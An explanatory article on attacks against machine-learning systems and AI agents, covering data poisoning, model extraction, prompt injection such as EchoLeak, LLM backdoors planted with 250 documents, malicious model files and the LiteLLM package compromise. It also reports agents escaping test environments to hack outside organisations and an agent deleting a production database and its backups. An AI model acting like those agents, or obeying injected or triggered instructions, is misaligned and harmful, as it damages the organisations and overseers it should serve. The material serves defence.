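In one test, the detector stored 1% of past traffic as labelled examples. When the attacker changed the label on every stored example, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. The paper describes this as happening "at a 1% budget", which refers to the share of past traffic stored, not the share of stored examples corrupted. A detector with no stored examples reached an accuracy of 0.0052 in the same experiments, so the attack did about as much harm as deleting the store.

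In the other attack, which is harder to spot, the attacker altered the timing between packets in some of the stored examples and labelled them harmless. The detector learned to associate that timing with safe traffic, a hidden rule called a backdoor, and then let through 95 to 100% of malicious traffic sent with the same timing. Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, so Ariffin and colleagues say ordinary monitoring would miss the attack. They may be too pessimistic, because the detector made errors on at most about 0.5% of traffic without the attack, and an operator used to that figure might notice a rise towards 3%.

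The difficulty of an attack depends on how the attacker gets records into the training data. Sending emails takes little effort, but editing a protected database requires a break-in, and an intruder who has managed that may have more profitable options. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) assumes a less privileged attacker, who can alter the incoming data once and never sees the trained model. It argues that most standard defences don't suit models that learn in stages, because those defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad. An attacker who controls most of one month's records could break that assumption while controlling very little of the total.

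### Copying a model through its answers

A simple model is easy to extract if the operator reveals its scores. Four queries are enough for the invented fraud formula:

| Query | Score |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to a known payee from a new account | 0 |
| $2,000 to a known payee from a new account | 2 |
| $1,000 to a new payee from a new account | 1.5 |
| $1,000 to a known payee from a one-year-old account | −1 |

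Subtracting the first score from each of the others gives weights of 2, 1.5 and −1. The constant must then be −2 for the first score to be zero.

A bank would normally reveal only whether it had blocked a payment. The thief could still find the limit for a new payee and a one-year-old account by starting with a range of $0 to $2,000 and halving it repeatedly, each time trying a payment at the midpoint. Ten payments would narrow the range to about $2, but the bank would block eight of them.

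Large models are much harder to copy. NIST cites work showing that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even building a copy that behaves the same way can take an impractical amount of computation. But an attacker can train a rough copy on answers collected from the target, then use full access to the copy to develop inputs that evade it. Inputs that evade one model often evade another trained for the same task. Researchers trained such a copy and used it to evade the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

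To extract a model, an attacker must pay for the queries and risk being noticed. Some researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of the hardware running them, which requires getting close to it. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) reviews the literature and reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most attack research concerns evasion.

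### What the defences achieve and cost

Adversarial training generates evasive inputs while the model trains, labels them correctly, and adds them to the training data. NIST counts it among the few defences that have remained effective. Training on stronger attacks makes the model more resilient, but the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs, and generating new attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation.

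The fraud example shows why accuracy falls. The bank could add $667 payments labeled as fraud to its training data, but plenty of honest customers also send $667 to a new payee. A model that scores each payment in isolation can't block the thief without blocking them too. If the bank handles a million payments a day, wrongly blocking an extra 0.1% means refusing another 1,000 legitimate payments daily. The running total works better because it helps the model distinguish the thief from most of these customers.

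Randomised smoothing, one of the defences with a mathematical guarantee, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. For some inputs, this proves that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. The guarantee is of little use against a thief who cuts the amount of a transaction by two-thirds, because the change is too large. For intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* concludes that most defences against gradient attacks require substantial resources and bring little benefit.

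Determined researchers have often defeated checks that reject suspicious inputs. NIST cites a study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, and later work that found detection as hard as building a robust model. Defences that obstruct the calculation of gradients have done no better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year and bypassed seven. Hiding the gradient also does not stop attackers who find adversarial inputs by trial and error.

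The detectors in the card-fraud experiments used a crude check that rejected any payment with a value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. Such a rule would refuse many legitimate payments, and it still did not stop the attack.

Query limits make trial and error harder. If an operator allows ten attempts per account, an attacker who needs 1,000 queries must get 100 accounts. NIST warns that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get round such limits, and strict limits also hinder honest customers who use the service heavily. Operators can also reveal less with each answer. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, which has several layers, the first of which are meant to stop attacks at scale. The system combines the layers' results and delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that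 stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are the most common.

To guard against poisoning, operators can restrict who may edit training records and labels, which would have denied the attacker in the intrusion-detector experiments the access he needed. They can also test each retrained model on a fixed set of trusted examples before using it, and keep the previous version in case the new one fails. This takes some storage and delays each update. The test would have caught the mislabelled store at once, since accuracy fell to almost nothing. It probably would have missed the backdoor, because the trusted examples would not contain the attacker's timing pattern. NIST describes methods for finding such patterns, but researchers designed most of them for image models, and some failed on malware classifiers.

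## Why agents that read outside text and hold access rights are hard to secure

An agent reads ordinary sentences and has tools to act on them, so a fraudster who gets it to read the right sentence may be able to use any of those tools. By contrast, a fraudster who fools a bank's scoring model can only change a score. Agents can also exceed their authority without being attacked. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

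### One request, from instruction to effect

Suppose the company with the forged invoices replaces its approval model with an agent built on an LLM. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, edit the supplier database and make payments. A clerk asks it to pay the invoices that arrived today, and five things happen:

1. A program around the model, called the harness, begins a text with the developer's standing instructions and adds the clerk's request.
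2. The harness fetches the day's emails and adds them to the same text. Engineers call this retrieval.
3. The model continues the text. In training it learned to predict what comes next, and here that is a tool call, a line in a fixed format asking for $10,000 to go to a certain supplier.
4. The harness reads the tool call and runs the payment software with the agent's credentials.
5. The bank moves the money. The harness adds the result to the text, and the model goes on to the next invoice.

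The model only produces text, which ordinary software turns into a payment. The company can therefore try to stop an attack before the email reaches the model, in the model itself, or between the tool call and the payment.

Suppose one of the emails comes from a fraudster. Below the invoice, he writes that the supplier has changed banks and asks the reader to update its record before paying. At the third step, the model may request a change to the supplier database, and the harness will make it. Every later payment to that supplier then goes to the fraudster, even though he has no account at the company and has never spoken to the clerk.

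### Why a stranger's sentence can work as an instruction

Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the fraudster's email all reach the model as the same kind of text. The harness records where each part came from, but the model receives only the words and any labels the harness puts around them. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an LLM treats all the text in its prompt as possible instructions. Researchers call the attack indirect when the instruction arrives inside a document. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its own rules.

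Older software had a similar flaw called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that it never runs the contents as a command. An LLM receives instructions and data through the same input. That input is also free-form text, which a program can't check against a fixed pattern as it can a date or a postcode.

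Developers can have the harness mark outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between the marks. This helps, but the marks and the warning are also text for the model to process, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow the warning rather than a fraudster's instruction in the marked text.

Even a perfect label would not fully solve the problem, because the company wants emails to influence the agent. A supplier may ask for half the money now and half on delivery, and a good clerk would do as he asks. Suppliers also change banks, so a message giving new account details may be genuine. A clerk can't tell from the wording alone, so she telephones the supplier on a number she already has. The agent can't tell from the wording either. A bank's assistant that reads customers' messages and a hospital's that reads referral letters have the same weakness.

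### The confused deputy

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued the joint report (CISA, 2026) that the NCSC's shorter guidance summarises. That report, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, describes an invented organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the first agent's decisions.

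An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. He is not authorized to approve payments, but the agent is, so he uses carefully worded requests to get it to change contracts and approve payments for him. No alarm goes off, and the attack takes longer to discover because the logs show a trusted agent taking actions it is permitted to take.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with fewer rights misuses a trusted program to do something they couldn't do directly. The payment system in the scenario checks whether the agent may approve payments, but not who requested this particular one.

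One remedy is to check the permissions of the person behind each request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates has permission to change files across a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Checking the employee's permissions would have blocked the request.

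Checking the user's access rights does not protect the invoice agent. The agent acts for the clerk, who is allowed to change a supplier's bank details, so the change passes the check even though the system has mistaken the fraudster's instruction for hers.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found this kind of flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's own files to answer questions. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Copilot could reach emails, Teams chats, and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint. It followed the company's permissions, so employees could use it to search only what they were already allowed to read.

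EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, let an attacker steal confidential information by emailing an employee, without needing a password. When the employee later asked Copilot about her work, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then caused Copilot to put confidential details from those documents into a web address in its answer. Her software contacted that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Researchers described the flaw as "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, although she did have to use Copilot.

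Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The two companies disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

EchoLeak was serious because researchers proved that it made data theft possible in a product that thousands of businesses used, but there is no known victim. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate it when they call it the first known case of an attacker "weaponizing" prompt injection to take data from a production system. If they mean that it was the first flaw of its kind, that is also doubtful. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

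EchoLeak was given an ID in a public vulnerability register and a severity score, which earlier weaknesses in models generally lacked. Microsoft ran the service, so it could fix the flaw for all users at once. But the fix closed only one route of attack and didn't give the model a reliable way to separate instructions from data.

### Training, filters and the number of attempts

Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions over those in a document. They can also filter its inputs for injected instructions and use a second filter to check its answers. All of these measures lower the attack's success rate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such filters but describe input controls as a partial remedy.

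A success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Suppose training and filters stop 99% of injected instructions, and each new wording has a separate 1% chance of getting through:

| Different emails the attacker sends | Chance that at least one works, if 99% fail | Chance that at least one works, if 99.9% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
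| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

If a company's defence becomes ten times as good, an attacker who sends ten times as many emails has about the same chance of success as before. Sending them may take little extra effort if software writes the variants. Two developers may also report attack success rates of 1% and 63% for equally secure models if the first measures one attempt and the second measures a hundred.

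The table is also based on the assumption that each email succeeds or fails independently of the others. If every email relies on the same wording, they will probably all fail or all succeed. An attacker who sees the results can do better than the table suggests by revising the wordings that nearly worked.

Test results also depend on the task. A model that resists injected text while summarising a web page may not resist it halfway through a long job with twenty tools. Testers must also decide what counts as a successful attack, since an agent that starts to obey but fails to finish has done no damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. An operator should therefore repeat the test on its own agent, with its own tools and documents.

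Combining defences helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Three filters that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their mistakes were unrelated. Operators shouldn't rely on that, because an attacker can design a single attack to get past every filter. Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, a filter on links and a restriction on which sites its software could contact. In EchoLeak, researchers worked on each in turn until one email could get past all three.

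### Limiting what the agent can do

The alternative is to assume that some injected instruction will get through and to limit what it can do. The attacker may still control what the model writes, but the software running the model can block some of its tool calls. Willison's rule for finding dangerous designs is that an attacker can steal data from any system that combines access to private information, exposure to the attacker's text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

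The rule covers theft of data. An agent that can pay or delete needs only the attacker's text and the wrong tool to do harm. The company could restrict its invoice agent in several ways, each with a cost:

| Design of the invoice agent | Worst result of an injected instruction | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, with training and filters | The agent changes a supplier's bank details and pays the fraudster | A few honest emails that the filter blocks |
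| It can pay only accounts already on file | The agent pays a real supplier money the company doesn't owe | Staff must enter new suppliers and changed details |
| It prepares payments and the clerk releases them | The clerk misses a false payment and releases it | The clerk's time |
| One model reads emails and fills in a form with a supplier number and an amount; separate software matches the form to an order and pays | The company pays the supplier for an order too early | Special requests in the email |

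The second design keeps its protection however many emails arrive, because repeating an attack doesn't help if the harness has no tool for changing bank details. The company can check this by reading the harness's code and the list of permissions, without running thousands of trial attacks.

In the fourth design, the model that reads the email has no tools, and the software that makes payments never receives the fraudster's text. The fraudster can still choose what goes into the form, so the software has to compare it with an order that somebody at the company placed. The design suits invoices because the software needs only a few numbers from them. It would work much less well for drafting replies to complaints, which depend on the whole message.

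Reddy and Gujral recommend a similar separation for Copilot, with outside emails kept apart from internal documents and access rights that depend on where a text came from. They acknowledge that an employee who then asks for everything about a project may get an answer that omits a client's email, even if that email is the project's most important document.

In the expected-loss expression, training and filters reduce the success rate, while limits on access mostly reduce the loss per case. Training and filters protect less as the number of attempts grows, so an operator with money at stake will probably want access limits as well, even for a very well-trained model.

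### When nobody is attacking

An agent may also harm the organisation it works for by following a legitimate request too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require restarts.

IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the company's entire production database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user first. This is the customer's side of the story, but whatever caused the deletion, the agent shouldn't have been able to erase the backups along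 with the database.

The AI companies' own cases went further, because their agents damaged or entered systems belonging to outsiders. The best known is the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Cadena 3's *India reporta actividad de agentes de IA descontrolados* (2026), it emerged in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

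Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said, as OpenAI had, that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations and websites, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed at least four instances by mid-October, according to *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (The Straits Times, 2026).

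Johnson writes that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. The number is a guess, but cybersecurity experts say the test environments lacked technical controls and outside monitoring, so some escapes could easily have gone unnoticed.

In September OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Press accounts differ on what the agents accessed. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes the hacking of a "national healthcare database", which sounds like patients' files. Cadena 3 reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to medical or criminal records. That finding is OpenAI's own, but Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid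 Protected Data Incidents*, also describes the target as a statistics reporting service. OpenAI disclosed the same month that agents had also reached data on American government sites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

### What the affected organisations missed

In India, unlike in Australia, agents from more than one company were involved, and they read confidential records. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on 15 October. AI companies had told it that their agents, during research and evaluation, had entered the live systems of several Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. CERT-In named neither the companies nor the organisations. According to Cadena 3, CERT-In also did not say whether the agents had changed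 anything.

NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that none of the Indian organisations had noticed the access, and that in most of the cases elsewhere the victims hadn't either. The article says that in every disclosed case, the AI companies raised the alarm after reviewing their own records. Organisations can't count on such a warning when the attacker is a criminal, who has no reason to report the intrusion.

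The weaknesses were old. Organisations had left credentials exposed in public code and application settings and had given cloud accounts excessive permissions, according to CERT-In, as quoted in Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*. CERT-In also observed agents finding and using the same exposed credential again in separate operations, so an organisation that leaves a leaked key valid after one intrusion risks another.

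CERT-In said that AI had exploited such weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than human attackers. The fall from days to hours in press reports comes from criminals' campaigns, which the agency investigated separately, and doesn't measure the test agents' speed.

CERT-In recommended that potential victims replace exposed credentials, including those in old versions of code, close unused internet connections, and keep logs for at least 180 days. The logs let an organisation find out what happened even if it learns of an intrusion late, which is likely. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes 59 public incidents, compiled by the security company Manifold, in which an agent did harm its operator did not intend. Half of the disclosures came more than about 70 days after the agent's first action, and only 24% fully explained the cause. Manifold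 sells security for AI and could count only what companies chose to publish, so the true median delay may well be different.

CERT-In advised firms using agents to give each run its own identity, which has limited access and expires soon after the run. A stolen or misused credential then gives access to fewer systems for less time, and the logs show which run used it.

The AI companies' cases are an uncertain guide for a firm with an invoice agent, because those agents were under test or doing research for their developers. Asking an agent to summarise a contract is much tamer. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of a back-and-forth chat, but that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long, difficult task and walks away. Korman has a commercial interest in this warning, since his firm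 sells security to the people he was warning. Still, PocketOS lost its database during a routine task, without any hacking.

### The October guidance on models under test

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term does not mean that the practices apply only to systems more intelligent than people.

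National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the new definition of a control incident, which requires an agent to have taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that broke the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. The agencies count actions an attacker caused through prompt injection as instructed, so those actions aren't the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore puts the Hugging Face breach and an attack like EchoLeak in different categories.

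An operator that finds a deleted database may not know at first which kind of incident it has. To find out, it needs to see what the agent read as well as what the agent did. The agencies advise keeping tamper-resistant logs of the model's written reasoning and of its tool calls, including those the system refused. These logs will often contain confidential documents, so storing them creates another target for thieves.

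The other practices assume that an agent will often find any mistake in the controls that confine it. Companies should give agents minimal access, run them on disposable machines, and send all permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should be able to stop an agent quickly and pause similar ones. Before restarting, they should show that the repaired controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. They should also notify outside organisations whose systems an agent entered, even if it only used those systems to reach another target.

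Agents are hard to monitor because they produce so much text. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, told Congress in October that leading AI companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch agents under test. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone and recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls. They also want leaders at these companies to know the risks before approving a restart.

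CISA and the NSA had helped write the May guidance on mitigating the risks of agents five months before this document appeared, so National Law Review is wrong to call the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers on the subject. Johnson more narrowly calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where companies test models. Its practices are mainly for AI developers, although operators can use many of them.

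### How much to let an agent do

The May guidance, which was written for operators, mainly advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since an organisation may be able to simplify or drop the process instead.

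Least privilege takes more work to apply to an agent than to an employee whose duties rarely change. The agencies recommend giving an agent credentials that cover one task and expire when it ends, and checking its permissions at every request. In their scenario, the procurement agent's permissions were checked only at launch. The agencies also advise operators to expand an agent's access in stages and to prevent it from editing its own logs or increasing its own rights.

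Reversibility means being able to undo what an agent has done. An operator can keep old versions of a record and restore them, but can't recall a confidential document that has already reached an attacker. The agencies therefore recommend human approval before high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could inject an instruction to treat a payment as routine.

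One objection to these limits is that they remove much of the reason for buying an agent, which is that it can read whatever arrives and finish the job. An invoice agent needs to read outside email to receive invoices and needs sensitive access to pay them. If a clerk must approve each payment, the company has bought software and kept most of the clerk's work. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, a law-firm commentary, makes the point mildly, advising companies to consider the recommendations alongside their business priorities, the pace of innovation and their tolerance for risk.

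The agencies accept part of this. They write that, until standards and tests improve, organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of "efficiency gains". They don't estimate how much efficiency would be lost, which depends heavily on where the operator places the limits.

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and a clerk needs six minutes to check each one, or 100 hours in all. In 950 of them, the bank details match the supplier's record, and the amount matches an order and is below $5,000. If the agent pays those without review and the clerk checks the other 50, she spends five hours, and the company still saves 95 of the 100 hours that full automation would save. A fraudster can no longer redirect a payment just by writing that a supplier has changed banks. The clerk may also check the 50 unusual invoices more carefully than she would check all 1,000.

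Read literally, the agencies' rule about low-risk tasks would probably forbid this arrangement, because the agent has access to a payment system. But the agencies also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person approve them as well when the stakes are high. Those recommendations would be hard to explain if the agencies expected agents to do only harmless work. They also note that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. The stricter rule makes sense for an operator that has not yet sorted its agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be reversed. An operator that has done this, and enforces the resulting limits in software outside the model, has a reasonable case for letting the agent do more.

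## What operators inherit from shared AI suppliers

An operator can set an agent's permissions, but it usually buys the model the agent runs on. The company in the invoice example would probably subscribe to a vendor's agent rather than build its own. The vendor would rent a model from a developer and run its software on a cloud company's machines. An attacker who corrupts any part of this chain can harm the company without sending it an invoice.

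| Stage | What an attacker could corrupt | What the company could see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages and other documents that the developer collects | Almost nothing, since developers seldom publish all their data |
| Base model | The parameters, through bad training data or a change to the stored file | The model's answers, and the file if the developer releases it |
| Model library, a site where people share models | A file that carries malware, or a fake under a trusted name | The uploader's name, the file format and any scan results, if the company downloads the model itself |
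| Software packages | A new version with malicious code in it | Every package on its own machines, but not on the vendor's |
| Cloud host | Accounts, stored documents and the running model | Its own settings and logs, but not the host's internal systems |
| Vendor product | The standing instructions, the filters and the links to other systems | How the product behaves, and whatever the vendor agrees to disclose |

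The company has the least visibility at the start of the supply chain, where one change can reach the most customers. British banks and insurers have the same difficulty. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of AI systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought. For those, most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

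### Planting a fault with 250 documents

Developers first train an LLM on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The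 researchers wanted a model that wrote normally until the phrase appeared and then produced gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. When each model had the standard amount of training text for its size, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of that text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier experiment had assumed control of 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

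If the invoice agent ran on such a model, anyone who knew the phrase could print it on an invoice. The agent would write nonsense where the harness expected a tool call, and payments might stop until somebody found the invoice. Every other company using the model would have the same weakness. The vendor's tests would miss it unless they happened to include the phrase.

The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could as easily plant a rule such as "pay this account whenever the supplier is German". Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, in which a developer teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a related test whose trigger made a model switch from English to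 German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

They did plant a more harmful behaviour at a later stage, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests.

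For an operator that downloads models from strangers, the fine-tuning test is more worrying than the main result, because anyone who fine-tunes a free model and uploads it controls all of the fine-tuning data. An outsider would have trouble getting examples into a large developer's fine-tuning data. For an operator that rents a model from a large developer, the main result means that the sheer quantity of text can't be relied on to dilute the poison, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned such a model.

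### Model files that run code

Opening a downloaded model file can also run malware on the operator's computer. Along with the model's numbers, some file formats hold a small program that rebuilds the model. The most common of these formats is pickle, the standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a sequence of commands, which Python carries out one by one as it loads the file. Some of these commands fetch a function by name and run it. A harmless file uses them to reassemble the model's parts, but a malicious file can use them to call the function that passes commands to the operating system, which lets malware run before anyone has used the model.

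Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face, the largest model library, in March 2025. Among repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, 44.9% contained a pickle file and 21% offered the model only in that format. SafeTensors, a safer format that stores only the model's parameters, has existed since 2022.

Users who need a pickle file have two main protections, scanners and restricted loaders. Scanners look for functions known to be dangerous, but Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Hugging Face's own scanner also flagged a popular language model that was harmless, which the researchers could confirm only by reading the source code of the library behind it. Restricted loaders permit only functions on an approved list. The one in PyTorch, the main library for building models, blocked at least one file in 15.4% of a sample of popular pickle-only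 repositories. Some software turns the restriction off so that its models will load.

PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, uses a library's source code to identify which functions its models need and blocks the rest. In their test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An operator using it would still need another way to load about one in five harmless models.

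SafeTensors removes this danger completely, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the parameters, because a poisoned model is also just numbers. It also doesn't help when the malware is in a separate file alongside the model. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a loading script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The page showed 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but HiddenLayer believed someone had almost certainly inflated the count to make the page look trustworthy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

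### The LiteLLM compromise

An operator's credentials can leak through the software around a model even when the model itself works correctly. LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program use models from many suppliers through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold keys to several AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index where Python programmers get packages.

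The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their own code. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to Trivy's compromise five days earlier. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that this exposed a token, a digital key that let the attackers publish under LiteLLM's name. They uploaded the packages directly, without changing the project's public source code, so a customer who read that code would have found nothing wrong.

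The malicious code searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attackers. In one version, it ran only when a program used part of the package. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the other version was worse, because installing the package was enough to trigger the code. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM tells affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

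LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI, which removed them, counts two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's longer estimate is more believable because, at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads across all versions.

The number of victims is smaller than 119,000, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day. But PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Some users hadn't chosen LiteLLM and received it because another package needed it.

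### Many operators, few suppliers

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers a survey in which firms named their outside suppliers. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of all cloud providers named. The equivalent share was 44% for model providers and 33% for data providers. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority repeated the survey in 2026. Lewis Silkin reports that the top three then had 79% of relationships with cloud and computing providers and 54% of those with companies that supply models over the internet. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important.

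The increase may partly reflect who answered. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and that most detailed findings come from 105 firms. The shares also count relationships, so they don't measure how much work each supplier does. They may understate the dependence, since a bank that buys products from five vendors may unknowingly be using the same model in all five.

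If many operators use one model, an attacker who finds wording that fools it can use the same wording against all of them. An outage also stops them all at once, even without an attacker. Members of the AI Consortium, a group of regulators and firms convened by the Bank of England and the FCA, raised a third possibility, that a bad update could cause the same error in many banks at the same time. Suppliers often change their models at short notice, and firms have little control over this, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

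The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) repeatedly raises this dependence and calls for a greater variety of suppliers, according to the law firm CMS. More variety might not make operators safer, because a large supplier can afford specialists whom a small hospital or water company could not, and it can fix a flaw for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. LiteLLM says that the attack did not affect customers of its hosted service or users of its official ready-made installation, which fixed the version of every component. The people at risk were those who installed the package themselves and let it update freely. Large suppliers can also be breached, as Hugging Face was in July 2026.

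Sharing a supplier can lower each company's risk of a breach while making it more likely that many companies are breached at once. Suppose 100 companies run their own models, and each has a separate 1% chance of a serious breach every year. On average, one company is breached each year, and five or more are almost never breached in the same year. If all 100 move to a supplier with a 0.5% chance a year of a breach that reaches every customer, each company's risk halves, but all 100 are breached together about once in 200 years.

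A small operator that looks only at its own risk should probably buy from the large supplier. A financial regulator, or an army that depends on commercial models, has more reason to worry about everything failing at once. One company can't remove that danger by switching to an obscure supplier, but it can plan how to work without the model.

### What the available checks catch

A digital signature shows who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. If OpenAI had signed its models and users had checked the signatures, they would have noticed that the fake Privacy Filter was not OpenAI's. But if a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned text and then signs the model, the signature will still be valid.

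Since the attack, LiteLLM has signed its ready-made installations, although the attackers had not corrupted these. Its move to publishing through PyPI's Trusted Publishers system is more relevant. The system replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones and lets users detect a release made outside the project's normal process. Anyone who checked could have detected the March packages this way, but an attacker who took over the normal process could still publish through it.

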